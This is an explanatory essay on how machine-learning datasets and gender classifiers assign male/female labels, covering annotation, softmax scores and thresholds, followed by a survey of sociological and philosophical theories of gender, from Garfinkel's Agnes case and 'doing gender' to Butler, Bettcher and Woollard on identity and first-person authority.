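# Gender as a Social Process, and What It Means for Classifying People in Machine Learning

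## What a gender label is in machine learning

A gender label is the value, usually "male" or "female", that a dataset or machine-learning model assigns to a person or a picture of one. Some labels come from forms that people fill in. Others come from a gender classifier, a model that assigns a label based on a face, body, voice or name. Engineers have built such classifiers since about 1990, and researchers also call the technique automatic gender recognition.

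Whether a label can record gender is disputed. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Mike Zajko (2020) wrote that sociologists no longer treat gender as an attribute that each person has, but as "a process, a 'doing', an identity", and also as a system that ranks people. This claim combines several theories that do not obviously agree with one another. It also depends on the meaning of "attribute", which is narrower in computing than in ordinary speech.

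### An attribute is a column in a table

A machine-learning dataset is, at its simplest, a table. Each row is one example, such as a person or a photograph, and each column holds one kind of fact about every row. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the input columns "features" and the answer column, which a model should learn to predict, the "label". It lists "attribute" as a synonym for "feature" and notes that in work on fairness the word often refers to "characteristics pertaining to individuals".

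Recording data in a column involves assumptions that nobody has to state. Each row has exactly one value, the permitted values are chosen before any data is collected, and the value is a property of the person the row describes. The last assumption makes sense for height, because people have a height before anyone measures it, and a second person measuring it properly would get nearly the same number. A gender column applies all these assumptions to gender.

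Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, found and rejected the same assumption in causal diagrams, the boxes and arrows that fairness researchers use to trace how one variable affects another. A box marked "Sex" implies that sex is a trait inside an individual that causes things outside, such as career objectives or an employer's taste for male candidates, and that a sex group is just the collection of people who share the trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann instead compare sex with religious status, because beliefs, practices and doctrines make up religious status rather than cause it.

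The gender column may still be useful. A company can use the Ms and Fs in it to find a pay gap, however sociologists interpret the letters. It is harder to say which fact about a person each letter records.

### Four facts that can end up in the same column

In an invented example, a hospital recorded Sam as female. Sam is nonbinary, meaning that Sam's gender identity is not simply man or woman. Sam has short hair and wears a suit jacket and a little eye make-up, a mixture that most people in Sam's city would call androgynous. A ticket clerk calls Sam "sir".

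| Term | Meaning | Sam's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | The entry that medical staff or a registrar make, usually from visible anatomy | Female |
| Gender identity | A person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else | Nonbinary |
| Gender presentation | How a person appears through clothes, hair, voice and manner | Androgynous |
| Perceived gender | The gender that a particular observer takes a person to have in a particular setting | Man |

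For most people the four match, which is why a single column works as often as it does. Cisgender people have a gender identity that matches the sex recorded at birth, while transgender people have one that differs from it. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, count nonbinary people as transgender. They also point out that some people are intersex, with bodies that do not fit the typical male or female pattern, so even the sex recorded at birth can involve a judgement made under pressure to choose one of two options. To misgender someone is to treat or label them, even politely, as a gender that is not their own, as the clerk did with Sam.

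The four facts also differ in how they can vary. A birth record is one entry from one day, while presentation can change with a change of clothes. Perceived gender is the hardest to store in a database because it depends on the person, the observer and the occasion, and another observer may well perceive the same person differently. To fit it into a column with one value per person, somebody has to write a rule that reduces the observers' judgments to a single answer, as builders of face datasets routinely do.

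### Building a gender classifier, step by step

*Vision-based Human Gender Recognition*, a survey by Ng, Tay and Goi (2012), opens by calling gender "an important demographic attribute of people" and divides the classifier's work into four steps: detecting the face, preprocessing the image, extracting useful features, and classifying. The classifier's builders need labelled images before it can run and a way to score it afterwards. At nearly every stage, someone decides what gender is, often without noticing.

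Building a face dataset starts with collecting pictures. Many early datasets used politicians and celebrities, whose photographs are plentiful and whose details are easy to look up. Others relied on web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy". If the builder keeps the search phrase as the label, the search engine determines which faces get that label. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) warned in *FairFace* that such searches may return only stereotypical faces, and tried to avoid this by taking most of their 108,501 faces from a huge pool of Flickr photographs without preselecting them.

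Ng and colleagues noted that none of the public face datasets they listed were designed for testing gender recognition. FERET, a very popular one, had no gender labels until two researchers supplied them for 212 men and 199 women. In CAS-PEAL-R1, a Chinese dataset, the gender is recorded in the image's file name.

Kärkkäinen and Joo paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label the gender of each face. Three workers labeled each one, and when at least two agreed, Kärkkäinen and Joo "took the values as ground-truth". Ground truth means the answers that builders use to train a model and to score it. Google defines the term as "Reality", but concedes that it is "not always completely, well, truthful", for instance when the label is a matter of opinion.

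If all three workers gave different answers, the face went to three more, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it if those disagreed too. This could happen for race, which had seven options, but not for gender, because three people choosing between two options always produce a majority. No face could be discarded because workers disagreed about its gender, and the dataset records a two-to-one split the same way as a unanimous vote. Sam would be labeled "male" or "female" depending on which three workers happened to be online.

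Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same images, and checked by hand the faces where the model and the label disagreed. This should catch misclicks. But it rechecks only faces whose labels don't fit the pattern the model learned from the first round, so any mistake the workers and the model share goes uncorrected.

Other teams have offered annotators different choices:

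- *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) added a third option, "unsure", which records the annotator's doubt and nothing about the person.
- *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) had nine annotators rate "perceived gender" on a five-point scale and averaged the ratings. (An average in the middle can mean nine people who saw an ambiguous face, or a panel that split.) The faces were synthetic, so perceived gender was the only kind available.
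- *Face4FairShifts* (2025) trained 66 paid annotators and went by majority vote, with at least three of them per image.

Gender labels made for one dataset can also determine the labels in another. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) used the FairFace model, which has a reported accuracy above 92%, to assign genders to a set of faces that had no gender labels. The experiment's labels were therefore based indirectly on the votes of one group of Mechanical Turk workers. The paper calls the result "apparent gender", warns that the labels can misrepresent transgender and gender-nonconforming people, and asks for a retest on people's real characteristics.

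Ng and colleagues list the removal of hair and neck among the standard steps for preparing a picture. Researchers who crop out the hair assume that the face itself matters and the styling does not. Others in the same survey added hair and clothing because people use them too. The choice of crop therefore changes which facts about Sam a classifier can use. Quaresmini and Zanotti report that hairstyle seems to play a large part even in systems meant to analyse only the face.

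In training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The form of the output is another choice. *Recognizing Semantic Features in Faces using Deep Learning* (2015) describes a network whose last layer has just two units, one for male and one for female, with a softmax function to turn their raw values *a* and *b* into scores:

score(male) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)  score(female) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

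The two scores add up to 1 for any image, even one without a face, so the larger score is never below 0.5. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) examined ten commercial image-analysis services and found that where a service gave a score for the gender it returned, the score was never below 0.5. For a photograph of a young woman beside a statue, Clarifai's classifier gave 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A classifier designed this way cannot answer "neither". At best, its score estimates how the annotators would have labelled the image, which is different from the probability that Sam is a man.

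### Thresholds and accuracy

To turn a score into a label, someone picks a threshold, which Google's glossary describes as "a value that a human chooses". Scores above it count as "male" (or "female"). *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The researchers gave it pairs of phrases such as "a face photograph of a man" and "a face photograph of a woman". They subtracted the picture's similarity to the second phrase from its similarity to the first, and labelled the picture male if the result was above zero.

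On whole faces this worked well. On crops of the eyes, their best version of CLIP labelled 98.8% of the male images correctly but only 54.86% of the female ones. Without changing the model or the images, they then moved the threshold from zero to the point that best balanced the two groups in the training data. Accuracy rose to 87.64% on female images and fell to 82.5% on male images. The test set held 5,946 female and 5,353 male images, so by rough arithmetic about 2,800 images, a quarter of the total, changed from "male" to "female".

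Defenders of the technology point out that customers can set thresholds too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, complained that a well-known audit of commercial classifiers overstated their errors by ignoring the confidence scores that most tools return (ITIF, 2019). This is a fair criticism of how the errors were counted, since a cautious customer can discard low-scoring results, but doing so doesn't remove errors made with high confidence. And of the services that Scheuerman and colleagues examined, Microsoft, Face++ and Baseapp returned a gender with no score.

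Finally, accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions, where "correct" means "the same as the label". Suppose annotators misgender 20 people in a set of 1,000. A classifier that reproduces their labels exactly has 100% accuracy and misgenders all 20, while one that gets everybody right has 98% accuracy. The 2015 network had about 91% accuracy, and a few of its predictions were counted as errors only because the ground truth was wrong.

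*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on the features that BLIP, an image-and-text model, extracts from faces, and the classifiers matched a dataset's gender labels more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that faces carry the information in those labels, but it doesn't show which of the four facts the labels record.

### From SexNet to CLIP

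In *SexNet* (1990), Golomb, Lawrence and Sejnowski trained a small neural network on 90 photographs of 30 by 30 pixels to output 1 for a male face and 0 for a female one. It misclassified 8.1% of faces, compared with 11.6% for human viewers. The viewers could be wrong because the labels did not depend on their judgments, whereas FairFace uses the majority judgment of viewers as the label. SexNet was one of the first attempts, though *Gender Recognition Based on Sift Features* (2011) credits Cottrell and colleagues with the first, a network that got 63% on 64 photographs. By the time of the 2012 survey, the usual tool was the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups of points. That same year a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and researchers soon applied such networks to gender, as *Efficient Gender Classification Using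 a Deep LDA-Pruned Net* (2017) recounts. Levi and Hassner's was an early example. CLIP can classify gender without being trained for the task, and Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues got 95.54% on full faces by giving it text phrases. It learned what "man" and "woman" look like from 400 million captioned pictures, but its score still depends on male/female labels that somebody assigned.

### What people use the labels for

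The survey by Ng and colleagues gives a fair sample of what people hoped to do with gender classification in 2012. Software could index photo collections by gender. A billboard could advertise wallets to men and handbags to women as they walked up. Cameras could help restrict a train coach or a hostel to one gender, or "assign a higher threat level to a specific gender".

A later fairness audit, *Beyond Content* (2025), tested whether a language's grammatical gender affects the people an image generator draws. It had three models label each picture "male", "female" or "neither", and required two to agree. It excluded pictures whose final label was "neither" from the percentages, so the male and female shares always sum to 100.

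Gender classification is still sold as a standard product. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, lists gender among the attributes the service returns for a face, along with the presence of sunglasses. AWS's developer documentation is more careful, explaining that the prediction is based on how a face looks in a single image and is not designed to categorise anyone's gender identity. A male actor in a long wig and earrings, for example, might be classified as female. AWS considers the feature best suited to aggregate statistics and recommends against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services. That advice would rule out the train coach and the hostel, as well as the selfie check for joining Giggle, an Australian women-only app.

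## The theory that gender is something people do

The theory that people do gender, rather than have it, grew out of the case of one patient, a woman researchers know by the pseudonym Agnes. She came to the psychiatry department of the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1958, when she was 19 (*Reframing Agnes*, The Paris Review, 2019). Her family had raised her as a boy, and she had lived as a woman since she was 17. She worked as a typist and had a boyfriend. She had breasts and a penis, and she wanted surgery to remove the penis, which she regarded as a mistake.

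Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist at the university, drew on 35 hours of taped conversations with her and published the case in 1967. He had founded ethnomethodology, the study of the mostly unnoticed methods people use to keep everyday life orderly. *Sex and the Sociological Dope* (Schilt, 2022) describes his work as sociology's first case study of someone who might now identify as transgender.

### What Agnes had to learn

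Agnes looked like a young woman, and most people who met her had no reason to think further about it, but she had not been brought up as a girl. West and Zimmerman (1987), in *Doing Gender*, the article that later made this line of thought famous, retell how she acquired that upbringing late and in secret. She learned from her fiancé's complaints about other women that sunbathing on the lawn outside her apartment was offensive, because other men could see her. She also learned not to insist on having her way, offer opinions or claim equality with men. Her fiancé's mother taught her the household skills that people then expected of a wife.

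Sociologists call this passing, which means getting others to see one as a member of a group, in this case women. Agnes had to keep passing. Public Seminar (2017) observed that she could pass or fail each time she went to the beach, on a date or to a party with girlfriends.

Garfinkel thought that everyone does the same work, but that most people learn it so early that they stop noticing it. Agnes had to do it deliberately as an adult, so she could describe it. Similarly, someone who learns a language at 17 can often state grammar rules that native speakers follow without knowing them. He concluded that "normally sexed persons are cultural events".

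Generalizing from Agnes to everyone requires an inference. Her case shows that a person can learn the conduct expected of women and that other people will then classify her by it, but not how much effort the same conduct takes from a woman with no secret to protect. In lives like hers, passing as a man also took effort. In a chapter of Clarke and Peel's *Out in Psychology* (2007), Susan Speer and Richard Green quote a trans activist, Jeanne B, who remarked that people ask what she does to pass as a woman but never how she managed to pass as a man for so many years.

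### The hormones

The clinic believed that Agnes had an intersex condition, then called testicular feminization syndrome, and that her breasts had grown on their own. Eight years after the study, she told the researchers that this was false and that from the age of twelve she had taken oestrogen pills prescribed for her mother. Garfinkel reported this in an appendix.

The disclosure makes the case useless as medical evidence, and it means the word "intersexed" in Garfinkel's title is wrong. It weakens the sociological claim much less, because that claim is about how other people came to treat Agnes as a woman. People at the insurance office where she worked as a typist did so without testing her hormones. If anything, the episode adds another example, since a team of specialists also accepted her account of herself.

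The problem is worse with Garfinkel's evidence. He knew about the lawn and the fiancé because Agnes told him, and she wanted an operation that the clinic could refuse, so she had a strong reason to sound like an ordinary young woman of 1958. Speer and Green complain more generally that the study contains very little first-hand interaction and treats people's later descriptions as accurate. Raby (2000), in *Re-Configuring Agnes*, argues that social scientists also recorded her story selectively, and feminist critics have accused Garfinkel of repeating stereotypes about young women. The case illustrates well how passing might be done, but a single account from someone with such a strong motive can't establish how everyone else lives.

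### Gender attribution

Garfinkel concentrated on the person who passes, whereas Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna's *Gender: An Ethnomethodological Approach* (1978) examines how observers decide that someone is a man or a woman. Kessler and McKenna call this decision gender attribution. The ticket clerk who called Sam "sir" had made a gender attribution.

People are certain that everyone around them is male or female, even though clothes hide genitals. Kessler and McKenna tell of a child who looked at a picture of someone in a suit and tie and explained that it was a man "because he has a pee-pee". The child could see only the suit, and so must have inferred from it that the person was a man, and from that that he had a penis, but gave the penis as the reason. Kessler and McKenna argue that adults also infer what someone's body is like from the gender they have assigned, then treat that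 body as evidence for the gender.

They differed from Garfinkel on who produces gender. The person being looked at supplies the first information, through talk and appearance. Once observers have decided on "man" or "woman", it is mostly they who maintain that classification. A deep voice, for example, might tip the decision at the start, but observers who have already decided that someone is a woman will hear her as a woman with a deep voice.

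In Speer and Green's view, this approach also removes the suggestion of deceit from "passing". Kessler and McKenna defined passing as doing something in order to be taken as one intends, and added that "everyone is passing". Speer notes that she is passing as a 34-year-old feminist academic, a home-owner and a competent driver. Kessler and McKenna drew on interviews with 15 transsexual people, two years of letters from a friend called Rachel, and some games and experiments, including one with drawings.

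### Sex, sex category and gender

The sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman turned these ideas into a general theory that gender is something people do. They argued that it is neither a set of traits nor a role, because a nurse is a nurse only at work, but people remain women or men in every setting. They also rejected the sociologist Erving Goffman's view that gender consists of small displays, such as a man offering to light a woman's cigarette, because such courtesies are optional and nobody can opt out of being seen as male or female.

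West and Zimmerman instead distinguished sex, sex category and gender, which people run together in ordinary speech. Sex is a classification by biological criteria that a society has agreed on, such as genitals at birth or chromosomes before birth. These criteria can conflict. Sex category is whether other people take a person to be male or female in everyday life. People sustain it through dress, hairstyle and similar signals, and others use it as a stand-in for sex, which hardly anyone checks. Gender is the activity of managing one's conduct in light of what people consider fitting for one's sex category.

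Before her surgery, Agnes was male by the biological criteria and female by sex category, and she was doing gender when she stayed off the lawn. Sex category and gender can also differ, since people may call a woman unfeminine without doubting that she is a woman.

West and Zimmerman borrowed the "if-can" test from the sociologist Harvey Sacks to explain how observers assign a sex category. Observers who can see someone as a woman do so, without first working through a list of criteria, unless something rules it out. Positive tests, in which a person has to satisfy explicit criteria, are rare outside law and bureaucracy, but they matter a great deal when they occur. The Other Sociologist's *Transgender Women's Experiences of Gender Inequality at Work* (2014) quotes a job applicant whose interviews ended suddenly when employers, checking the right to work, saw the female marker on the applicant's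 birth certificate. The applicant could not prove that this was the reason, but it looks very much as if the applicant had passed the if-can test in person before failing a positive test based on the certificate.

### Accountability, and why nobody can opt out

The theory's central idea is accountability, which means being open to others' judgement of how well one's conduct fits one's sex category. People can do gender without conforming, because to do gender, in West and Zimmerman's words, is "to engage in behavior at the risk of gender assessment".

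Their best example comes from the sociologist Everett Hughes, writing in 1945. A young woman engineer had designed an aeroplane. By custom, the designer went on the first flight and then gave a dinner for the men who had built the plane. Her colleagues urged her not to fly, but she did. She also gave the dinner and paid for it, as a man would have, then left after the first round of toasts, "like a lady". If a male designer had left then, people would have seen him only as leaving early. But people could comment on everything she did that day, including the flight, as something a woman had done.

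Children learn this young. In a study by Spencer Cahill, a boy of four and a half was fiddling with the clasp of a necklace when a preschool aide asked if he wanted to put it on. He said it was for girls. The aide pointed out that kings wear things around their necks, and that the boy could pretend to be a king. He answered that he was a boy, not a king.

The argument that nobody can opt out runs in four steps:

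1. Other people place nearly everyone in a sex category on sight, whether or not the person wants it.
2. The category stays relevant in virtually every situation.
3. Where it is relevant, others may judge what a person does as the conduct of a woman or a man.
4. Acting under that risk is what "doing gender" means, so people do gender whatever they do.

West and Zimmerman draw a conditional conclusion, that doing gender is unavoidable to the extent that a society divides people by supposedly essential differences and enforces the division. The fourth step is a definition, so it cannot be tested. The main empirical claim is the second step, which they hedge by writing that sex category is relevant everywhere "or even approaches being so".

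### An encounter in a computer shop

West and Zimmerman reprint an account by Diane Margolis, who went into a shop to ask about computer paper and could not tell whether the salesperson was a man or a woman. She looked for facial hair and found smooth skin, which some men have. A loose shirt hid the chest. The shoulders were small for a man and broad for a woman, the fingers were slender, the knuckles were a bit large, and the voice was in the middle range. The salesperson's manner towards her didn't help either. Margolis left without knowing, and it still bothered her a couple of years later.

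In the theory's terms, Margolis could not assign the salesperson a sex category. The salesperson's sex was hidden throughout, as a person's sex nearly always is. People usually assign a sex category from clothes and hair, without having to think. Margolis began checking knuckles only when clothes and hair didn't settle the matter, and the checks didn't settle it either, because each feature she examined occurs in both women and men.

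Her embarrassment illustrates accountability. She hid her curiosity because she assumed the salesperson would be hurt to learn of it, as if people owe one another a clear display of gender and the salesperson had failed to give one. She also felt answerable for failing to see what a competent adult should see at a glance.

But the salesperson answered her questions about the paper perfectly well, and nothing in that exchange depended on the missing category. West and Zimmerman can correctly say that it was relevant because it disturbed her, but gender was relevant in a stronger way for the engineer, whose colleagues tried to keep her out of her own aeroplane. The theory treats both cases alike and gives no way to distinguish an encounter in which gender decides something from one in which somebody is merely thinking about it.

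### How doing gender supports inequality

West and Zimmerman argue more broadly that all this conduct makes an unequal arrangement look natural. For example, women's and men's heights overlap a good deal, but people tend to pair off so that the man is taller, and then in most couples it makes sense for him to reach the top shelf.

Sarah Berk found in 1985 that wives did the vast majority of the housework even when they had jobs, and that both spouses tended to call this fair. When a household needed more work, the wife did more, but the husband's share did not change. Berk's explanation was that the couple was producing not only clean children but also a proper wife and husband.

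*Undoing Gender* (Deutsch, 2007) cites several studies in which the imbalance in housework sometimes grew when the woman earned more than the man. In Sweden, men who earned less than their wives cut back on housework. These findings count against the rival explanation that whoever earns less has less bargaining power and so does more of the housework. They are probably the best evidence that something like doing gender goes on in homes, though they come from patterns in who does what and not from watching couples hold each other to account.

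When someone breaks the pattern, West and Zimmerman add, others question that person's character and leave the arrangement alone.

### Judith Butler's performativity

The philosopher Judith Butler reached a similar view from a different direction in *Gender Trouble* (1990). Butler's term, performativity, goes back to J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances do things instead of describing them. For example, an official marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Butler treats gender as performative in this sense. "It's a girl" sounds like a report, but it also starts a long series of acts, by the child and everyone else, that make the child into a girl. As these acts are repeated, they come to look like the expression of an inner nature that was there all along.

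West and Zimmerman reverse cause and effect in the same way. They draw on a study by Pamela Fishman, which found that in conversations between heterosexual partners, the women had to ask more questions and fill more silences. People saw this work as part of women's nature rather than as something the women were doing.

West and Zimmerman start with people interacting face to face, who know the rules and manage their conduct accordingly, while Butler starts with the norms, carried in language, law and medicine, that determine which kinds of person make sense at all. *Doing justice to someone* (posted online in 2012) opens with "the power of regulation, a power that determines, more or less, what we are". For Butler, there is no ungendered person behind the acts who decides to perform them, so performativity is not a performance in the theatrical sense. In the computer shop example, West and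 Zimmerman study what Margolis checked, whereas Butler would ask why Margolis had only two answers to choose from.

Speer and Green side with the sociologists. They find Butler's theory abstract, object that it examines no concrete material, and point out that Garfinkel had said much the same about sex more than two decades earlier. The sociologist Dorothy Smith wrote, more harshly, that postmodern feminists had "reinvented the wheel". Garfinkel did make the point first, but watching customers and clerks cannot explain why a society has two sex categories and not three. Explaining that requires studying laws, records and medical practice, which is roughly where Butler looks for the answer.

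### Whether the theory can explain change

By 2007 other publications had cited "Doing Gender" 634 times. Francine Deutsch, a psychologist, called it groundbreaking but argued that it had become a theory of why nothing changes. She mainly criticized its definition of doing gender as acting at the risk of judgement. Under that definition, a woman who obeys the norms and a woman who defies them are both doing gender, so the theory has no separate word for defiance. The theory also easily explains why people would comply but does not explain well why anyone would resist.

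Deutsch then read the articles published in 2005 that cited the original. Most described how people preserve gender differences, even where one might expect them to weaken. Elite women footballers built up their strength while taking care not to look too muscular. Men who taught young children and wanted to be nurturing were suspected of being paedophiles, and schools gave them the most difficult pupils, which turned them into disciplinarians. Only one article, on women's leisure, discussed how the theory could explain change.

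West and her colleague Sarah Fenstermaker had already answered a version of this charge. They said that when people fail to live up to a norm, the link between that conduct and the sex category may weaken, but accountability "is invariant", so people will go on doing gender in other ways. Deutsch quotes this as an admission. It can also be read as distinguishing two kinds of change. The rules can change, as when an engineer's colleagues stop caring whether a woman flies, or people can stop judging one another as women and men at all. West and Fenstermaker's reply accounts for the first kind of change but almost rules out the second.

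The 1987 article leaves more room for change than its later defence. In it, West and Zimmerman wrote that laws such as the proposed Equal Rights Amendment, which would have put sex equality into the US constitution, could loosen accountability in general and even give people grounds to ask why there need to be two sex categories. If doing gender is unavoidable only to the extent that a society enforces the categories, people should do less of it in a society that enforces them less. The later defence drops that condition for no obvious benefit when it calls accountability invariant.

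The survey is weaker evidence than the argument about the definition. It shows how researchers used the theory during one year, and they may have looked for persistence because that was what they wanted to explain. Deutsch herself credits the theory with making fast change conceivable. If people respond to current expectations, rather than learning gender once in childhood, change doesn't have to wait for a new generation, and women who grew up in the 1950s can lead lives very unlike their mothers', as many did. She proposed that researchers study "undoing gender", meaning the conditions under which interactions become less gendered, and ask whether gender is ever irrelevant.

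### Whether it turns identity into a performance

Another objection comes from transgender scholars. If gender is something people do, a transgender woman's gender can seem to be an act, and a more suspect one than other people's because she had to learn it. West and Zimmerman rejected this reading. They wrote that Agnes was not "faking" what "real" women do naturally, since other women were doing it too. But in the same paragraph they listed her with Kabuki actors and Dustin Hoffman's character in *Tootsie*, a man who dresses as a woman to get work. Unlike an actor, Agnes had no time off, and by West and Zimmerman's own account this is what distinguishes gender from Goffman's displays.

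Some of the complaint applies to Butler, or to Butler's early readers. *Making life livable*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, objects that early queer theory used transsexuality as proof that all gender categories are fictions and gave transgender people a place only as a political vanguard. Many transgender people don't want to overthrow the categories and would like to live in one of them undisturbed. Raewyn Connell (2012), a sociologist and a transsexual woman, argues in *Transsexual Women and Feminist Thought* that the central fact about transition is how strongly gender resists change, rather than how fluid it is. She had been one of seven commentators in a symposium on West and Zimmerman's theory, and they replied to the commentators in *Accounting for Doing Gender* (2009).

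The theory does not fully explain Agnes's own case. West and Zimmerman use Cahill's research to explain how children acquire a gender identity. Adults offer a small child the choice of being a "baby" or, depending on the child's genitals, a "big boy" or "big girl", and the child takes the more flattering option. That account predicts that Agnes would have become a boy, since everyone around her held her accountable as one for 17 years. The theory can explain how she kept her place as a woman once she had it, but not why she wanted it enough to start taking her mother's pills at twelve.

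Despite this, scholars in transgender studies still use the theory. The sociologist Catherine Connell has used it to study transgender people at work. Raewyn Connell also accepts that doing gender takes work, and in a first-person account of transition she describes relearning how to dress as part of that work. She writes that the clothes help other people recognise the "new" gender, adding in brackets that it is actually the old one.

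## The theories of gender as an identity and as a hierarchy

Connell's aside that her "new" gender was the old one makes sense only if people can have a gender before anyone else responds to it. Robert Stoller and Ralph Greenson coined the term "gender identity" for this in 1964. Stoller defined it as "the sense of knowing to which sex one belongs", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Trans Issues*. Doctors and many transsexual people combined the idea with what philosophers now call the wrong-body account, which holds that the identity is innate, or fixed from an early age, and that the body does not match it.

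Talia Mae Bettcher, a philosopher and a trans woman, thinks that trans people are right about their genders but that this account gives the wrong reason. In *Trapped in the Wrong Theory*, Bettcher (2014) compares gender to bingo. People may be born with skills that make them good at bingo, but nobody can be born with a sense of being a bingo player, because bingo is an invention. If "woman" is a social category, she argues, a sense of being a woman can't be innate either. This argument leaves room for an inborn sense of one's body, which some trans writers defend. Bettcher replies that societies constructed the categories male and female too, which is more contested. She also asks why an inner sense should outweigh chromosomes, hormones and genitals. She therefore needs another reason to accept a trans woman's statement that she is a woman.

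### First-person authority

Her reason is first-person authority, the special standing people have when they speak about themselves. Bettcher argues that in trans communities, "I am a woman" works more like "I am sad" than like "I am tall". Other people can correct a claim about height by measuring the speaker, but they mostly defer to someone who says they are sad. The speaker also takes responsibility for the feeling by declaring it.

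Rea, in *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity*, distinguishes two kinds of authority that people could have over their own gender. Epistemic authority means that people's judgments about their own gender are better than anyone else's. Ethical authority means it is wrong for others to attribute a different gender to them, regardless of who knows best. In 2009, Bettcher claimed only that people have ethical authority.

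Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, uses an example from the philosopher Gus Turyn to explain why this may not be enough. Dana meets Chris, who is nonbinary, at a bar. She privately believes that Chris is really a man, but says "they" all evening to avoid giving offence. Chris would have reason to feel hurt on finding out. A duty to behave politely doesn't cover what Dana believes, and a duty to believe that Chris is nonbinary invites the reply that nobody should have to believe something untrue out of kindness. Graham Bex-Priestley reports hearing much the same reply from anti-trans activists.

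Woollard answers it by developing Bettcher's idea that a gender claim is not a report. On Woollard's account, the speaker takes up a category, which makes sense of her past and gives her reasons for acting in future. Similarly, someone who calls herself a philosopher commits to taking the norms of philosophy seriously, including any she wants to change. A successful claim to be a woman makes the speaker a woman, much as an official's words marry a couple.

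A claim's success depends on whether the category fits the person's actions as a whole and the story by which she makes sense of them. Usually nobody else has seen enough of her life to judge that. Woollard concludes that the person's own word is the best evidence others can get, that overruling it is nearly always arrogant, and that a successful claim makes itself true. All this holds in almost all cases. Bettcher's own 2025 book, *Beyond Personhood*, accepts that people have some power to settle their gender by claiming it. But it rejects the idea that they have epistemic authority over it, because many trans people spend years being wrong about their gender and other trans people often notice before they do.

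### Whether anything can check a self-report

If only the speaker can judge a claim about their own gender identity, other people cannot tell a mistaken or dishonest claim from a true one. *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority* (2017) objects that giving people epistemic authority over such claims assumes they are unrealistically reliable about themselves.

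Woollard replies that gender claims can fail, and that outsiders can occasionally tell when they do. In 2022 a gunman killed five people at Club Q, a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs. Days later the defence lawyers said that their client was nonbinary. Woollard thinks others may reasonably judge that this claim failed, even if it was sincere, because the killings are almost impossible to reconcile with it. She also doesn't accept the taunt "I identify as an attack helicopter" as a gender claim, because people use it to mock such claims.

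These cases are extreme. In ordinary cases, Woollard's theory gives an outsider almost nothing to check, and she accepts this and regards the privacy as a merit. Her view is a reasonable account of how friends or colleagues should treat one another, but it is less helpful to someone writing a rule for a prison or a sports league, where the classification affects other people's interests.

*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* describes a compromise in which a weaker authority gives people a right to recognition if they can defend their self-identification against challenges. The difficulty is deciding whom to challenge. In another of Turyn's examples, Evan treats cisgender people's word about their gender as decisive and trans people's as weak evidence. Requiring only trans people to defend their self-identification would apply the same double standard.

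### Dominant and resistant meanings of "woman"

Another reason Bettcher doubts that an outside check could be neutral is that people who disagree about whether a trans woman is a woman may be using the word differently. In the meaning most of society uses, "woman" is tied to genitals. Clothes hide the genitals but also indicate which kind a person has, so people who learn that a trans woman has a penis say that she is "really a man". If she passes as a cisgender woman, others may expose her as a deceiver, and if she is open about being trans, they treat her as a pretender. The sociologist Laurel Westbrook analysed media reports on 232 killings, which described 56% of the cases as the result of a sexual encounter in which the killer felt tricked.

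Some trans communities use the word "woman" with a resistant meaning that rejects the dominant practice. In these communities, a trans woman's body doesn't count against her being a woman, and she may even be a typical example. Bettcher imagines a trans woman whose friends and lovers have known her as a woman for years. If the police arrest her, the jail may house her with men.

This also leads Bettcher to criticise West and Zimmerman's claim that people hardly ever check the sex behind a sex category. She replies that this is true of most people's lives, but that trans people live with the risk of a check every day.

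Gender-critical feminists, who reject gender identity as a basis for deciding who is a woman, dispute the resistant meaning. Kathleen Stock argues that "woman" ordinarily means "adult human female", and that feminists shouldn't revise that meaning because sex is real and matters, for example in medical treatment and in the obstacles pregnancy creates. In response to a similar argument by Alex Byrne, Robin Dembroff denies that the word has one standard meaning. Bettcher adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that speakers can keep the information Stock wants by distinguishing trans women from cisgender women.

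Facts about bodies don't determine which of the word's meanings people should use, so Stock could be right about biology and still be wrong about the word. Bettcher's argument doesn't settle which meaning to use either. She shows that a resistant usage exists and makes sense to the people who use it. To recommend it to everyone else, she needs a moral argument rather than one about meaning, and she offers one by arguing that the dominant practice does harm.

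### Jenkins's internal map

Bettcher's theory leaves open what a gender identity consists of. In *Amelioration and Inclusion*, the philosopher Katharine Jenkins (2016) proposes that a person has a female gender identity if their internal "map" serves to guide someone society classes as a woman through the social and material realities typical of women's lives. This map may be largely unconscious.

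Jenkins uses body hair as an example. One woman feels that hairy legs would be wrong for her. Another is happy with her hairy legs but knows that she is breaking a rule about how women should look. A man with equally hairy legs breaks no rule and doesn't feel that he does. Both women have a map formed to guide someone classed as a woman, though only one follows the rule. On this account, a gender identity consists of the norms people experience as applying to them, whether or not they follow them. A nonbinary person's map isn't formed to guide someone classed as a woman or someone classed as a man.

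The map has to relate in some way to real norms. Jenkins imagines a person who thinks of herself as a woman but knows none of her society's norms for women, and believes that femininity means wearing green socks. On this account, she would not have a female gender identity.

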